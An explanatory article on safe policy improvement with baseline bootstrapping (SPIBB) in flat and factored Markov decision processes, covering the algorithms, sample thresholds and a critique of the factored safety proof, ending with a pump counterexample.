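# Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping in factored and structured environments

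## What does safe policy improvement promise, and why does it need so much data?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The program usually learns by trial and error in a simulator, where it can make many mistakes without harm. In safe policy improvement, a policy already runs the system, perhaps one that engineers wrote by hand. Its operators have a record of what it did and what happened next, and they cannot collect more data. The task is to compute a better policy from that record, with a guarantee that the new policy will not be much worse than the old one.

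The guarantee matters most where mistakes take a long time to appear. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give crop management and clinical tests as examples. The outcome of a treatment may take years to appear, so a bad update could stay in use for a long time. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, notes that stakeholders are unlikely to agree to switch policies if there is a real chance that the new one performs considerably worse.

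### States, policies and records

The standard model of such a system is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition function P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step, the decision-making program (the agent) takes an action a in the current state s and receives the reward R(s,a), and the system moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

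A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state s a probability π(a|s) for every action a. The value of a policy in an environment M is the total reward that it collects on average from the start state, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π, M) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now. If no single reward exceeds R_max in size, no value can exceed R_max/(1−γ) in size. A known bound on the size of values is usually called V_max.

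The policy already in use is the baseline policy, π_b. The batch D is the fixed set of trajectories that it produced, each one a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Two counts summarise the batch: n(s,a), the number of times that action a occurs in state s, and n(s,a,s'), the number of those times on which s' came next. Dividing one by the other gives an estimate of the transition probability,

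P̂(s'|s,a) = n(s,a,s') / n(s,a),

and the Markov decision process with these frequencies in place of the true probabilities is the estimated model, M̂. The true environment, M*, remains unknown.

The best policy in M̂ can perform very badly when deployed. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 25-square grid where the agent moves in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. They generated a batch, trained a policy on it and measured the policy's value, repeating this 100,000 times. On average the policies beat the baseline, but a fair number were catastrophic, in some cases even when the batch was large. The baseline performed some actions very rarely, so a few state-action pairs appeared in the batch only once or twice. If a rare action happened to end well on those occasions, M̂ contained a shortcut that did not exist in M*, and the optimised policy relied on it.

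### The criterion

Safe policy improvement rules out this kind of failure, up to a stated tolerance. A method satisfies the criterion if the policy π that it computes meets the condition

Pr( V(π, M*) ≥ V(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the admissible loss and δ is the failure probability. With probability at least 1−δ, the value of the new policy is no more than ζ below the baseline's. The probability covers the luck of the draw in the data, since another batch from the same baseline would have led to another policy. (Laroche and colleagues start from a version that runs the other way, with a probability over the environments that could have produced the batch in hand.)

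The criterion is weaker than its name suggests. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that because ζ allows some slack, a method can meet the criterion without improving anything. Simão notes that a method that always returns the baseline meets it too. "Safe" here means safe relative to the baseline. If the baseline drives a robot into a wall on one run in ten, the criterion allows the new policy to do the same. To address this, Galesloot and colleagues add a separate mechanism that blocks actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. The criterion also concerns average performance over runs, so a policy can meet it and still do badly on a particular run.

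M* is unknown, so a method has to ensure the condition indirectly. The usual approach is to define a region around M̂ that contains M* with probability 1−δ. The region consists of all models whose transition probabilities are within some L1 error of the estimated ones. The L1 error is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities, and ranges from 0 for a perfect estimate to at most 2. If a policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline in every model in the region, it is also at most ζ worse in M*, as long as the region contains M*.

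Searching directly for the policy with the best worst-case margin over the baseline is computationally intractable, since Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proved in 2016 that the problem is NP-hard. An easier approach requires much more data. If every state-action pair occurs often enough in the batch, M̂ is accurate everywhere and its optimal policy is safe without further precautions. Real batches do not meet this condition, and Simão reports that even on small tasks the count of the rarest pair is almost always zero.

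### Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping

The SPIBB algorithm of Laroche and colleagues drops the requirement that every state-action pair be well sampled. It optimises the policy where data are plentiful and copies the baseline where they are scarce. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the resampling technique in statistics.

1. Count n(s,a) for every state-action pair in the batch, and build M̂.
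2. Choose a count threshold m. Every pair with fewer than m samples goes into the set of bootstrapped pairs.
3. Start from the baseline and compute, in M̂, how much reward each action leads to in each state under the current policy.
4. Update the policy in each state. Every bootstrapped action keeps exactly the probability that the baseline gave it. The remaining probability all goes to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated value.
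5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

The threshold m determines how many pairs are bootstrapped. At m = 0, no pairs are bootstrapped and the procedure is ordinary reinforcement learning on M̂. When m is larger than any count in the batch, every pair is bootstrapped and the output is the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues call this version Π_b-SPIBB, after the set Π_b of policies that agree with the baseline on all bootstrapped pairs. They also tried a relaxed version, Π_≤b-SPIBB, in which the new policy may give a bootstrapped action less probability than the baseline did, though never more. Their worked example has one state and four actions, two of them with too few samples:

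| Action | Estimated value | Samples | Baseline | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | too few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a₄ | 4 | too few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action a₄ looks best, but its estimate is based on too few samples, so neither version raises its probability above 0.2. The versions differ in how they treat a₁, which looks worst based on equally few samples. Π_b-SPIBB keeps a₁'s probability unchanged, while Π_≤b-SPIBB moves all of it to a₃.

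The proof no longer holds with this small relaxation. The estimate for a₁ may be low only because of one or two unlucky samples, and a policy that abandons the action on such evidence could lose an amount of value that the theory does not bound. Laroche and colleagues nevertheless found Π_≤b-SPIBB to be safer than Π_b-SPIBB in most of their experiments, and better on average. Their explanation is that a sensible baseline already takes good actions more often, so an action it seldom takes is more often than not a poor one. When they collected the data with a uniformly random policy instead, Π_b-SPIBB did slightly better. The relaxed version's good results therefore seem to depend on the quality of the baseline, which no theorem covers.

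For Π_b-SPIBB there is a theorem. Suppose that on every well-sampled pair the L1 error is at most ε. Then the value of any policy in Π_b differs between M̂ and M* by at most 2εV_max/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) enters because a small error in each transition accumulates over the steps that the policy looks ahead. The baseline belongs to Π_b, and so does the new policy, which has the highest value in M̂ of all policies in that set. Applying the bound once to each of them gives

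ζ = 4εV_max/(1−γ) − [ V(π, M̂) − V(π_b, M̂) ].

The first term is the loss due to estimation error. The bracket is the new policy's improvement in the estimated model, which offsets that loss.

Errors on bootstrapped pairs do not appear in the bound, even though M̂ can be badly wrong there, because of how the proof groups time steps. The agent takes bootstrapped actions with the baseline's own probabilities, so the proof treats a whole stretch of them, from one free choice to the next, as a single long action. The batch contains direct samples of where these long actions lead only if the baseline produced it, which is why the theory requires data from the baseline. In practice, breaking this requirement did limited harm. With data from the random policy, both versions of SPIBB still beat the competing methods, though they were no longer completely safe when m was 10 or less and the batch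 held 20 trajectories or fewer.

How much the precaution helps depends on how good the baseline is. Laroche and colleagues tested baselines of varying quality in randomly generated environments with 50 states. When the baseline was poor, ordinary reinforcement learning on M̂ did better than SPIBB on small batches and was among the safest methods, because almost any change was an improvement. When the baseline was close to optimal, SPIBB was the only approach whose worst 1% of runs stayed acceptable. Systems that people have already tuned carefully are presumably closer to the second case.

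### Where the demand for data comes from

Everything now hangs on m, the number of samples at which an estimate counts as reliable. Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, state the threshold for the flat case, in which each joint state is a separate item with no structure in common with any other:

m = (2/ε²) log( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ).

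(The original has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, because Laroche and colleagues estimate the rewards as well as the transitions.)

The formula for m comes from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. It bounds the probability that an estimate from n samples has an L1 error of ε or more by (2^|S| − 2) exp(−nε²/2). The 2^|S| term appears because the L1 error is large exactly when the estimate gives some group of next states too much probability, and there are 2^|S| possible groups. The estimates must be accurate for all |S||A| state-action pairs at once, so the failure probability δ is divided equally among them. Setting the bound equal to δ/(|S||A|) and solving for n gives m.

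The logarithm expands to |S| log 2 + log(|S||A|/δ), so the threshold grows in proportion to the number of states. In most systems of interest, a state is made up of several variables, such as the temperatures of several rooms. Each combination of values is a separate state, so |S| is the product of the number of values each variable can take. With k yes/no variables there are 2^k states, which is 256 for eight variables, 65,536 for 16, and more than a billion for 30.

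SysAdmin, a standard test problem that Simão and Spaan use, gives a numerical example of this. An administrator looks after a network of computers, each either working or down. A machine is more likely to fail when a neighbour is down. At each step the administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing, and the reward grows with the number of working machines. Simão and Spaan's version has 8 machines in a ring, with connections running both ways, and an episode lasts 40 steps. This gives 2⁸ = 256 states and 9 actions, or 2,304 state-action pairs.

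With δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the threshold is about 188, of which the term |S| log 2 contributes 177. Simão and Spaan use a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the error term 4εV_max/(1−γ) equal to 400εV_max. No policy can fall short of another by more than 2V_max, so unless we count estimated improvement, the theorem rules anything out only if ε is below 0.005. At that value, the threshold is about 15 million samples of each state-action pair. A network of eight computers would have to run for a very long time to produce that many, especially because the baseline takes some actions far less often than others.

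Nobody uses thresholds that large. Simão and Spaan looked for the smallest m at which flat SPIBB remained safe in their SysAdmin experiments, and chose 50. With m = 50, the formula gives an ε of about 2.7, which is more than the largest possible L1 error. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at that setting, and the evidence for safety is the algorithm's behavior in the tests. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, take the common practice of tuning the threshold by hand as a sign that these methods scale poorly in the number of samples.

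Part of the excess data requirement comes from a loose bound. Engelen and colleagues cite a tighter analysis in which the logarithm contains 8|S|²|A|²/δ, without the term 2^|S|. For SysAdmin, this reduces the logarithm from 188 to about 21. The number of samples needed per state-action pair no longer grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the number of pairs still does. As variables are added, a batch of fixed size spreads more thinly over the pairs, and most counts stay below any reasonable threshold. SPIBB then returns the baseline almost everywhere, so the guarantee still holds but the policy improves little.

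The problem is worse with a deterministic baseline. Because π_b always takes the same action in a given state, the batch contains no samples of the alternatives. Those state-action pairs are all bootstrapped and keep their baseline probability of zero, so flat SPIBB cannot change the policy however large the batch is.

### Factored models

All these counts treat two states that differ in only one variable as unrelated. This is wasteful in the ring of computers, where the flat method learns about machine 1 separately for each condition of machine 5, even though machine 5 is on the far side and has no effect on whether machine 1 stays up. Standard methods have this problem because, as *Deep SPI* (2025) describes them, they take the states as given and fit the model to observed frequencies, without learning a representation.

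A factored Markov decision process makes the common structure explicit. Its states are combinations of values of the factors X₁, …, X_|X|, where each factor has its own finite set of possible values. For each action, every factor has a set of parents, which are the factors whose present values determine the distribution of its next value. A factor may be its own parent. The largest number of parents that any factor has is the in-degree, d. The transition function then takes the form of a product,

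P(s'|s,a) = ∏ P(x_i' | parents of X_i, a),

with one term for each factor, where x_i' is the value of X_i in the next state and the parents have the values that they take in s.

Simão names two assumptions behind this form. One is that the next values of the factors are independent of one another, given the present state and action. In SysAdmin, this means that if we know which machines work now and which one the administrator reboots, learning that machine 1 has just failed doesn't change the probability that machine 2 failed in the same step. A shared power supply would break the assumption, because both machines could fail together for a reason not included in the present state.

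The other assumption is that each factor depends on only a few parents. Simão and Spaan illustrate it with three rooms in a row. The first room shares a wall with the second but not the third, so its next temperature depends only on the current temperatures of the first two rooms. To predict it, we can use every past occasion when those two rooms had the same temperatures as they do now, regardless of the third room's temperature. If a factor has many parents and the model lists them all, the product form is still correct but no longer useful. Each additional yes/no parent doubles the number of cases to estimate, and a factor that depends on every factor has as many cases as there are joint states.

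The unit of estimation in a factored model is the transition component, which is the distribution of one factor's next value for one action and one setting of the factor's parents. In SysAdmin, each machine has three parents, itself and its two neighbours, so d = 3 and the parents have 2³ = 8 possible settings. With 8 machines and 9 actions, the number of components is |Q| = 8 × 9 × 8 = 576. Each component has one unknown number, the probability that the machine will be working at the next step. The flat model of the same network has 2,304 distributions over 256 next states, or 587,520 unknown numbers.

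The gap widens as the network grows. In a ring of 16 machines with 17 actions, the flat model has more than 1.1 million state-action pairs, while the factored model has 2,176 components, each still with one unknown number. A count threshold for components can therefore depend on |Q| and the number of values of a single factor instead of |S|.

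## How does the algorithm count samples per factor instead of per state?

Flat SPIBB counts how often the baseline took an action in the exact current joint state. Factored Π_b-SPIBB, which Simão and Spaan introduced in 2019, instead counts, for each factor, how often the baseline took the action while that factor's parents had their current values. It uses these counts to estimate the model and to decide which state-action pairs to bootstrap. The optimisation that follows is the same as in flat SPIBB.

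### What the algorithm needs to know in advance

The algorithm takes the batch D, the baseline π_b, a target accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. Unlike flat SPIBB, it also needs an expert to supply a dependency function, which describes the structure of the environment. Given a state, an action and a factor, this function returns an identifier. If two state-action pairs have the same identifier for a factor, the factor's next value follows the same distribution in both. The expert only has to know which pairs share a distribution for each factor, because the algorithm estimates the probabilities from the batch.

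In his thesis, Simão replaces the identifiers with a list of parents for each factor and action. These lists are easier to read but slightly less general. In the SysAdmin network, machine 1 behaves the same way whether the administrator reboots machine 5 or does nothing. An expert could pool the samples from both cases by giving machine 1 the same identifier, whereas a separate list of parents for each action keeps the samples separate.

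The algorithm also needs the baseline's action probabilities, because it copies them wherever data are scarce. If only the batch of records is available, one can estimate the probabilities from it, as Galesloot and colleagues note for SPIBB in general.

### From counts to an estimated model

The algorithm keeps two kinds of counter for each factor X_i. Let u be one setting of the parents of X_i.

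- n_i(u,a) is the number of recorded steps on which the baseline took action a while the parents of X_i had the values u.
- n_i(u,a,x') is the number of those steps after which X_i had the value x'.

Dividing one by the other gives the estimate of a transition component:

P̂_i(x'|u,a) = n_i(u,a,x') / n_i(u,a).

Every recorded step provides a sample for every factor. In SysAdmin, one step adds one sample to one of the flat model's 2,304 state-action pairs. In the factored model, the same step adds eight samples, one per machine, to the 576 components. A component therefore has 32 times as many samples on average as a state-action pair. The ratio is 32 because the five machines that are not parents have 2⁵ combinations of values, which all contribute to the same count.

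To predict a whole next state, the algorithm multiplies the estimates for the individual factors:

P̂(s'|s,a) = ∏ P̂_i(x_i'|u_i,a),

where u_i stands for the values that the parents of X_i have in s. Together with the rewards, these products form the estimated model M̂.

A component that never occurs in the batch has no estimate because the ratio is 0/0, so an implementation needs a convention for this case. In a later version of the algorithm, Simão sets all next-state probabilities to zero for any state-action pair with a missing component. When a run in M̂ reaches such a pair, it earns no reward after that step.

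### When a pair escapes bootstrapping

Each factor has its own count threshold m_i, because a factor with more possible values takes more samples to estimate. A state-action pair (s,a) escapes bootstrapping only if

n_i(u_i,a) ≥ m_i for every factor X_i.

If even one factor has too few samples, the algorithm bootstraps the whole state-action pair, because M̂ predicts the factors jointly. For example, the batch might contain hundreds of samples for seven machines but only one for the eighth, in which that machine happened to stay up. M̂ would then predict with certainty that the eighth machine stays up, and a policy could come to rely on this.

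Once the algorithm has the bootstrapped set, it optimises the policy in M̂ as flat SPIBB does. Simão and Spaan also define a relaxed version, Factored Π_≤b-SPIBB, which, like its flat counterpart, has no safety proof.

### The same counters in an exploration algorithm

Simão and Spaan took the counters, and the rule that every factor must have enough samples, from factored R-max, an algorithm for agents that can still interact with their environment. The original R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, treats a state-action pair as unknown until it has enough samples. Until then, the agent plans as if the pair earned the maximum reward and led back to the same state. This makes the pair look as valuable as any pair could be, so the agent seeks it out. After enough visits, an estimate based on the samples replaces these assumptions. Simão traces the factored version to a paper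 from the same year by Guestrin, Patrascu and Schuurmans, *Algorithm-Directed Exploration for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*.

This kind of optimism does not work with a fixed batch because the agent cannot visit the unknown pair to learn its value. The invented reward would stay in the model and draw the new policy toward the least-known parts of the environment. Factored SPIBB applies the same test but copies the baseline wherever a pair is unknown. Laroche and colleagues had already described flat SPIBB as the "flip side" of optimism in the face of uncertainty. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement in Factored Environments*, a workshop paper that preceded the factored algorithm, Simão and Spaan (2018) say they combine ideas from exploration with safe policy improvement.

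The strict rule is a bigger drawback here than in R-max, because an R-max agent that lacks samples for one component can collect them until the pair becomes known. With a fixed batch, no more samples can be collected, so the pair stays bootstrapped however well the batch covers the other factors.

### The least-sampled factor decides

In Simão and Spaan's example of three rooms in a row, the parents of room 1 are rooms 1 and 2. They give no numbers, so suppose that each room has ten temperature levels. There are then 1,000 joint states, but rooms 1 and 3 have only 100 parent settings each.

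The middle room, however, shares a wall with both of the others. If its next temperature depends on the temperatures of all three rooms, it has 1,000 parent settings, one for each joint state, so its count n₂(u,a) equals the flat count n(s,a).

Suppose the rooms are now at levels 4, 6 and 7, and the action is to turn up the heating in room 1. The batch contains 40 samples of this action with rooms 1 and 2 at levels 4 and 6, and 35 samples with rooms 2 and 3 at levels 6 and 7. Only 3 samples match all three levels. With a threshold of 20 for every room, rooms 1 and 3 pass but room 2 fails, so the algorithm bootstraps this state-action pair.

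The same thing happens throughout this building, because the counts for rooms 1 and 3 include every sample that counts for room 2 and so can never be lower. If all three thresholds are equal, the bootstrapped set is the same as the one flat SPIBB would produce with that threshold. M̂ is more accurate for the two end rooms, but the algorithm can still change the policy only where flat SPIBB could.

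Simão and Spaan conclude from the example that the algorithm would need fewer samples to change how it controls room 1. With three rooms, the shorter list of parents for room 1 is not enough to achieve this. The factored thresholds could also be lower than the flat one, which is plausible because a distribution over ten levels is easier to estimate than one over 1,000 joint states. Alternatively, the expert could use identifiers to pool the middle room's samples over all actions that only change the heating in room 1.

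The savings become much larger as the building grows. A row of six rooms has a million joint states, but no room has more than three parents, so none has more than 1,000 parent settings. The table assumes 100,000 samples of one action, spread evenly over the joint states.

| Rooms in a row | Joint states | Parent settings of a middle room | Average samples per joint state | Average samples per setting of a middle room |
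|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

Each additional room divides the flat count by ten but leaves the factored count unchanged. With six rooms, flat SPIBB would bootstrap almost every state-action pair, while the factored version would have about 100 samples for each component of the middle rooms and 1,000 for each component of the end rooms.

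A single highly connected factor can undo this. Suppose the state also includes the reading of an electricity meter, which depends on the temperatures of all six rooms. The meter has at least a million parent settings, and its average count is at most 0.1. Every pair must also pass the meter's threshold, so almost every pair is bootstrapped again, even though the estimates for the rooms are as good as before. The bootstrapped set therefore depends on the in-degree d rather than the average number of parents.

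Uneven data have a similar effect. Real baselines keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures, so some settings occur constantly and others almost never. Suppose that each room's component has a 90% chance of passing its threshold, independently of the others. All six components then pass for about 53% of pairs. With 30 rooms, all of them pass for only about 4%. Neighbouring rooms share parents, so their data shortages would tend to coincide and the real figures would probably be somewhat higher. The number of factors still matters, even when each has few parents.

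### Choosing an action that the baseline never tried

Factored counts also make it possible to change a deterministic baseline. Flat SPIBB can never do this, even with more data, because the batch contains no samples of the alternative actions.

A factored model can assemble a prediction for an untried action from samples collected in other states. Take four machines in a row, each of which depends on itself and its immediate neighbours. In the state (down, down, up, up), the baseline always reboots machine 1, so the batch has no sample of rebooting machine 2 there. But the baseline does reboot machine 2 in two other states:

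- state A, (down, down, up, down), with 30 samples
- state B, (up, down, up, up), with 25 samples

Each machine needs a state in which its own parents match:

| Machine | Parents | Parents' present values | Source | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | down, down | A | 30 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | down, down, up | A | 30 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | down, up, up | B | 25 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | up, up | B | 25 |

With a threshold of 20, all four machines pass, and the pair escapes bootstrapping with n(s,a) = 0. Suppose that machine 1 stayed down in 27 of its 30 samples, machine 2 came up in all 30, machine 3 stayed up in 20 of 25, and machine 4 stayed up in 24 of 25. The estimated probability that only machine 1 is down at the next step is 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.96, or about 0.69. (The 2019 paper requires only the factor's own value to match the present state. Simão's thesis corrects this to the values of all its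 parents.)

Factored Π_b-SPIBB requires more than a good estimate for the new action before it can choose it. The baseline reboots machine 1 with probability 1. If that state-action pair is bootstrapped, it keeps all of that probability and leaves none for the new action, so both actions have to pass the test. The relaxed version, Factored Π_≤b-SPIBB, only requires the new action to pass, because it can take probability away from the baseline's action even when that action has too few samples.

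How far this generalisation reaches also depends on how the baseline chooses actions. If it always reboots the lowest-numbered machine that is down, it never reboots machine 2 while machine 1 is down, so no state in the batch can supply the missing components for that case. A deterministic baseline is easier to improve if its choices depend partly on distant factors, because the same action then occurs with many different local settings. In Simão and Spaan's SysAdmin test with a deterministic baseline, the factored algorithms found enough of these matches to improve the policy, but no flat algorithm did.

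Factored SPIBB can take an action in a state where the baseline never took it, which flat SPIBB never does. In that case, the batch contains no direct observation of the outcome to compare with the prediction, so the algorithm relies on the dependency function being correct.

### What still happens state by state

Factored SPIBB uses the structure to estimate the model but not to plan. It goes through every joint state to build the bootstrapped set, and again to compute the new policy. Simão and Spaan ran their experiments on problems with at most 500 states, using a flat transition function and flat value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state. For the six-room building, a flat transition table would have 10¹² entries for each action. This kind of planning is therefore least practical in the environments where factoring saves the most samples.

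Earlier work on factored exploration also separated learning from planning. Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, assumed access to a procedure for finding approximately optimal policies. Deng, Devic and Juba (2021), in *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions*, did not need such a procedure, but assumed that the value function is a linear combination of suitable local terms. Their algorithm is for ordinary reinforcement learning and does not address improvement over a baseline.

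This kind of assumption is necessary because the value function usually lacks the simple structure of the transitions. In the ring of eight computers, the condition of machine 1 depends on three machines after one step, five after two steps, and all eight after four. The value function adds up rewards over many steps, so it can depend on every factor at once. For the same reason, Simão and Spaan did not develop a factored form of value-based SPIBB, an alternative that plans with estimated values for bootstrapped pairs and follows the baseline whenever the agent reaches one. An effective factored version would need a compact value function, which most factored environments do not have.

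Simão and Spaan also assume a known reward function. They suggest that it could be estimated in a similar way if it is a sum of local parts, as in SysAdmin, where each working machine adds to the total. This would be easiest if the batch recorded each part separately. With only the total, the algorithm would first have to work out how much each part contributed.

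## Why does the improvement guarantee carry over to factored models?

Simão and Spaan give a safety theorem for Factored Π_b-SPIBB with the same bound on the loss as in the flat case:

ζ = 4εV_max/(1−γ) − V(π, M̂) + V(π_b, M̂).

As before, the estimated improvement offsets the loss from estimation error. Factors do not appear in the formula, and structure affects only the number of samples needed to reduce the L1 error of a predicted next-state distribution to ε.

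The proof bounds the error of each transition component, combines these errors into one for the whole state, and chooses count thresholds at which all the bounds hold at once. It then inserts the result into the proof for flat models. The earlier steps are sound, apart from slips that are easy to correct. The last step fails to cover actions that the baseline has rarely or never tried in a given state, and for these actions the bound can be false even when the assumed structure is right.

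### The error of one component

Weissman's inequality, which produced the flat threshold, holds for any distribution over a finite number of values. For a component of factor X_i with n samples it reads

Pr( ‖P̂_i − P_i‖₁ ≥ ε₁ ) ≤ (2^|dom(X_i)| − 2) exp(−nε₁²/2),

where dom(X_i) is the set of values that X_i can take and the double bars stand for the L1 error. In the flat version, the number of values is |S|. A machine in the SysAdmin network has only two values, so the factor in front is 2 instead of 2²⁵⁶ − 2. The exponential is the same in both cases.

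The inequality requires independent samples from a single distribution. If the dependency function is right, pooling across joint states meets this condition.

The inequality also requires a fixed n, but the proof applies it to a number of samples that depends on how the recorded runs unfolded. A machine that happens to stay up longer provides more samples of what happens to working machines. The flat proof has the same flaw. One remedy is to estimate each component from only its first m_i samples. Another is to require the inequality to hold for every count up to the total number of recorded steps N, which adds log N to the logarithm in the threshold.

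### From components to whole states

The algorithm predicts a whole state by multiplying component estimates, so the proof must bound the error of the product using the component errors. Simão and Spaan use Strehl's 2007 lemma that the joint distribution has an L1 error of at most ε if every component has an L1 error of at most ε/|X|. They cite it without a proof, but it can be proved briefly by replacing the true factors with their estimates one at a time.

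Fix a state-action pair and let H_k be the product in which the first k factors have their estimated distributions and the rest have their true ones:

H_k = P̂_1 ⋯ P̂_k · P_{k+1} ⋯ P_|X|.

H_0 is then the true joint distribution and H_|X| is the estimated one. H_k and H_{k−1} differ only in factor k. When we add up |H_k − H_{k−1}| over all next states, the distributions of the other factors each sum to 1, which leaves exactly ‖P̂_k − P_k‖₁. The total error cannot exceed the sum of the individual changes, so

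‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≤ ‖P̂_1 − P_1‖₁ + … + ‖P̂_|X| − P_|X|‖₁ ≤ |X| · ε/|X| = ε.

For example, suppose two machines stay up with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the estimates are 0.8 and 0.7. Each component then has an L1 error of 0.2.

| Next state | True | Machine 1 replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| up, down | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| down, up | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
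| down, down | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Each replacement changes the distribution by 0.2, so the lemma bounds the joint error at 0.4. The actual error between the first and last columns is 0.32 because some changes cancel.

The argument works separately for each state-action pair and uses only the |X| components that the pair depends on. The algorithm can therefore rely on its prediction for one pair while other parts of the model are still inaccurate. For the argument to hold, the true distribution must also be a product, and a wrong structure adds an error that the lemma does not include.

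### The threshold

Each component now has to be accurate to ε/|X|, and all of them have to be accurate at once. Simão and Spaan divide the failure probability equally, so that each of the |Q| components may fail with probability δ/|Q|. Setting ε₁ = ε/|X| in Weissman's inequality, dropping the −2 and solving for n gives the count threshold for factor X_i:

m_i = (2|X|²/ε²) log( |Q| 2^|dom(X_i)| / δ ).

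Inside the logarithm, the factored threshold m_i has |Q| where the flat threshold has |S||A|, and 2^|dom(X_i)| where the flat threshold has 2^|S|. The second replacement matters far more, because with k binary factors |S| is 2^k, while |dom(X_i)| stays at 2. However, m_i is also multiplied by |X|², which does not appear in the flat threshold. If the in-degree is fixed and the number of actions grows no faster than a power of k, m_i grows roughly as k² log k.

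The published derivation of this threshold contains three slips. In the step that leads to the union bound, Simão and Spaan write that the probability of a joint error of ε or more equals the probability that some component has an error of ε/|X| or more. The joint-error probability can be smaller. In the two-machine example with ε = 0.4, an error of 0.2 for machine 1 and none for machine 2 meets the component condition, but the joint error is only 0.2. The equals sign should be "at most", which is enough for the proof because only an upper bound is needed. The equality also appears in Simão's thesis.

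The proof also adds up failure probabilities over all |Q| components, although the bound δ/|Q| holds only for those with enough samples. The others can be left out of the sum because the algorithm bootstraps every state-action pair that depends on them. The proposition as worded bounds the failure probability for each pair separately, but the safety theorem requires all the predictions to be accurate at once. The union bound establishes this stronger statement.

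### From accurate predictions to a safe policy

For the last step, Simão and Spaan write that their proposition can replace the corresponding one in the flat proof, and that the rest of the proof is similar. The thesis does the same. Whether this substitution works depends on what the flat proof requires.

The proof for flat models uses long actions, which make the model a semi-Markov decision process, where actions can last several steps. For each well-sampled pair (s,a), Laroche and colleagues define a long action that begins by taking a in s and ends in the first state where the baseline draws a well-sampled action. Every recorded occurrence of a in s starts one recorded run of this long action. Their proposition uses these runs to show that if n(s,a) reaches the threshold, the estimates of where the long action ends and how much reward it collects are both accurate to within ε.

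The error in a policy's estimated value is therefore at most 2εV_max/(1−γ). One εV_max comes from the reward collected during long actions and the other from where those actions end. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a bound half as large would hold, but they don't prove it.

The flat argument also has a small gap. M̂ predicts a long action by chaining one-step frequencies, but the proposition is about the frequencies of complete runs. The two can differ, for example when M̂ pools samples of a bootstrapped pair from runs that reached it in different ways, and the proof does not show that they are close enough.

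The gap in the factored proof is larger. Simão and Spaan's proposition bounds the error in the distribution of the next state after one step, while the flat proof needs a bound for the entire long action. The two bounds are the same if no bootstrapped pair follows, because the long action then lasts only one step. Otherwise Strehl's lemma does not apply, because the state where a long action ends generally does not have a product distribution. In the ring of computers, the conditions of machines 1 and 3 after two steps both depend on whether machine 2 was up after the first step, so they are not independent.

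The gap matters most for state-action pairs that the baseline never tried. Only the factored algorithm can exempt these pairs from bootstrapping, and the batch contains no run of their long actions. Samples from other states help predict the next state, but they may provide no information about what the baseline's actions do in that state. The same problem arises when the baseline has tried the action only a few times. The published text addresses neither case.

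### An example in which the bound fails

The following example does not come from the SPIBB papers, but it meets their assumptions. Three pumps feed a pipe. Each pump is on or off, and the pipe is intact or burst. There are two actions:

- "Start" switches pump 3 on and leaves everything else unchanged.
- "Wait" leaves the pumps unchanged, but if all three are on, the pipe bursts and stays burst.

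The penalty per step is 0.01 while the pipe is intact and 1 once it has burst. With γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. Every run begins with the pipe intact, pump 3 off, and either pump 1, pump 2 or both on, with equal probability. The baseline starts pump 3 if only one of the other two is on, and waits if both are on or pump 3 is already running.

Now consider the state in which pumps 1 and 2 are on and pump 3 is off. The batch has no sample of "start" here, but it does have samples for every component:

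- Runs with only pump 1 on show that pump 1 stays on after "start".
- Runs with only pump 2 on show the same for pump 2.
- Both kinds of run show that pump 3 comes on and the pipe stays intact.

The system is deterministic, so these estimates are exact. The baseline always chooses "wait" in this state. With a large enough batch, both "wait" and "start" pass any threshold, so the algorithm can choose either.

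If the algorithm chooses "start", all three pumps are on. The batch has no sample of waiting in that state, so this state-action pair is bootstrapped and the new policy must copy the baseline, which waits. Under Simão's convention for missing components, M̂ contains no further rewards or costs after this point. Starting pump 3 therefore appears to cost about 0.02 in total, compared with 1 for waiting forever, so the algorithm chooses it. In reality, the pipe bursts and the total cost is about 98.

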